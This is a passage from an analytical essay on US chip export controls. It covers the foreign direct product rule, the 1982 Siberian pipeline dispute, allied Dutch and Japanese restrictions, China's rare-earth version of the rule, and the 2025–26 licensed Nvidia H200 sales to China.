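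The affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks after the announcements, a loss of about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell.

The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that BIS had not restricted. Perhaps they feared that those customers would be restricted next or would pass goods on to a listed company. The economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

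A fall in share prices measures the losses investors expected, which can differ widely from what the companies actually lost. Patel said investors panicked in October 2022, but equipment sales to China then rose. The study also covers only the suppliers' costs, and a government may reasonably accept $130 billion in losses if it thinks the security benefit is large enough. But if a supplier spends less on research because it has lost profitable Chinese sales, the controls gradually weaken the technological lead they depend on.

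### The Siberian pipeline

Foreign companies have to bear such costs even though they have no say in choosing the government that imposes them. Allied governments objected to this long before the United States restricted Huawei.

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that made equipment under American licences. A French company could therefore break US law by delivering a turbine built in France under a contract signed before the ban. The FDPR rests on a similar legal idea, that American technology remains under American control after a foreign company has turned it into something else.

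The European Community protested that this violated international law. France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies to comply with the American ban. In September 1982 a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company in The Hague, to deliver its goods, ruling that the United States had no jurisdiction over the contract. Washington cut off American exports to some of the companies that shipped their goods. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

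No allied government ordered a foundry to keep supplying Huawei in 2020. One reason is that few allies wanted Huawei's chips enough to confront Washington, whereas European governments had badly wanted the pipeline. Another is that a turbine maker that already had American designs could finish its order without further American help, but a chip factory constantly needs spare parts, software and visits from its suppliers' engineers. TSMC would have had trouble operating for long if it had openly defied BIS.

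### Dutch and Japanese consent

That dependence makes it surprising that Washington spent so long asking the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines. BIS restricted American toolmakers in October 2022, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began controlling 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring licences in September for the more advanced of ASML's older lithography machines.

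Discussing the December 2024 rules, Schneider argued that the long negotiations were legally unnecessary. He said the United States could have applied the FDPR to any company that used American technology and threatened violators with billion-dollar fines. He thought the machines were too complex for foreign companies to redesign without American parts, as satellite makers had done in the 1990s. In his view, the Biden administration held back because it valued cooperation with allies after the strains of Trump's first term.

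Allen's commercial reason for seeking consent was that companies in countries that didn't join could fill the gap American ones left. Fuller had made a similar point in 2021, citing interviews in which American equipment makers said Japanese companies were actual or potential competitors in virtually every area the Americans dominated. A Japanese company that saw American law as a permanent threat to its sales would have had a strong reason to redesign its products without American parts. Japan's government is also better placed than BIS to inspect a Japanese factory or stop a Japanese engineer from servicing a machine in Shanghai.

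Seeking consent also slows the controls. According to Allen, negotiations with allies, industry and other US departments produced more than 200 pages of rules and took about a year for each update. Patel expected the Dutch and Japanese to adopt their own versions months later, as they had after October 2022, which would give Chinese customers more time to buy.

BIS eventually combined the two approaches. Its December 2024 rule exempts shipments from Japan and the Netherlands but still covers a machine that the Japanese company Tokyo Electron ships from Malaysia. Allen explained that this coverage is useful because a government without similar reach can restrict what leaves its own territory but has trouble stopping its companies from supplying the same customer from elsewhere. Japanese companies had gotten around Japan's own restrictions on chemicals for South Korean chipmakers this way.

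In this form, the FDPR gives allies a reason to write their own rules, because a country that does so can keep American officials out of its companies' licensing. The companies' agreement is less voluntary than the word "consent" implies, but their governments keep control of enforcement.

### China's version of the rule

In October 2025 China claimed similar jurisdiction over foreign goods. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the new rules were the first to cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, among other things, and China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply.

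The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 61 used two tests that closely resemble American ones. A foreign-made item could need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, a much stricter version of the de minimis rule. It could also need one if the maker had used Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making, which is similar to how the FDPR works. The ministry planned to review applications involving advanced chips case by case, so a Dutch or Taiwanese company might have needed permission from both Washington and Beijing for the same sale.

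China suspended these rules for a year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American affiliates rule, which would extend the Entity List to subsidiaries, is suspended until the same date. Exporters in China still need licences for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, under April 2025 rules that the truce did not change.

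The matching dates suggest that each government is holding back its rule in exchange for the other doing the same. If so, China's imitation has already limited American policy, because the United States gave up a rule it had put into force.

China's version may not last as long as the American one. An etching machine takes decades of experience to develop, whereas refining rare earths is mainly dirty, unprofitable work that other countries had left to China. They could rebuild the industry in some years if they paid for it. It would also be very hard to trace 0.1 per cent of a product's value through a long supply chain. But a rule doesn't need to last for decades to be useful in a trade negotiation, and a threat to stop car factories within weeks can be more persuasive than gradually restricting computing power.

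### Selling the chips after all

While BIS was widening the controls, the White House began approving sales of chips those controls covered. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, but that summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS eased its licensing policy the next month.

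The terms were unusual for a security control. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips for China had to pass through the United States, where Nvidia paid a 25 per cent tariff on them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Then Beijing held the chips back. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The following month China let some in under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

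Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. Even at $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for only 120,000 chips, so either the report is too high or most of the chips in Hong Kong were unsold or sold in other quarters. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland.

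The approvals make little sense if the aim is to deny China computing power. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 600,000 H200s would equal about 760,000 Ascend 910Cs, at least two and a half times as many as SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could build in 2026 with Chinese memory. A single licensing decision could have outweighed much of what the controls on memory and chipmaking machines had achieved.

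Another possible aim, which Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang promoted, is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and take customers away from Huawei. That policy is also coherent, but it requires selling China many good chips, and it works only if Beijing lets companies buy them. Chinese officials evidently valued protecting Huawei's market more than getting 600,000 faster processors. For most of 2026, therefore, China's import restrictions did more than American export law to keep the H200 out of Chinese data centres.

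The sales also weaken Washington's argument to its allies. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted their own companies because the United States told them that advanced AI chips in China were a security threat. Washington will find it harder to ask ASML to give up sales for that reason while it collects a 25 per cent tariff on those chips.
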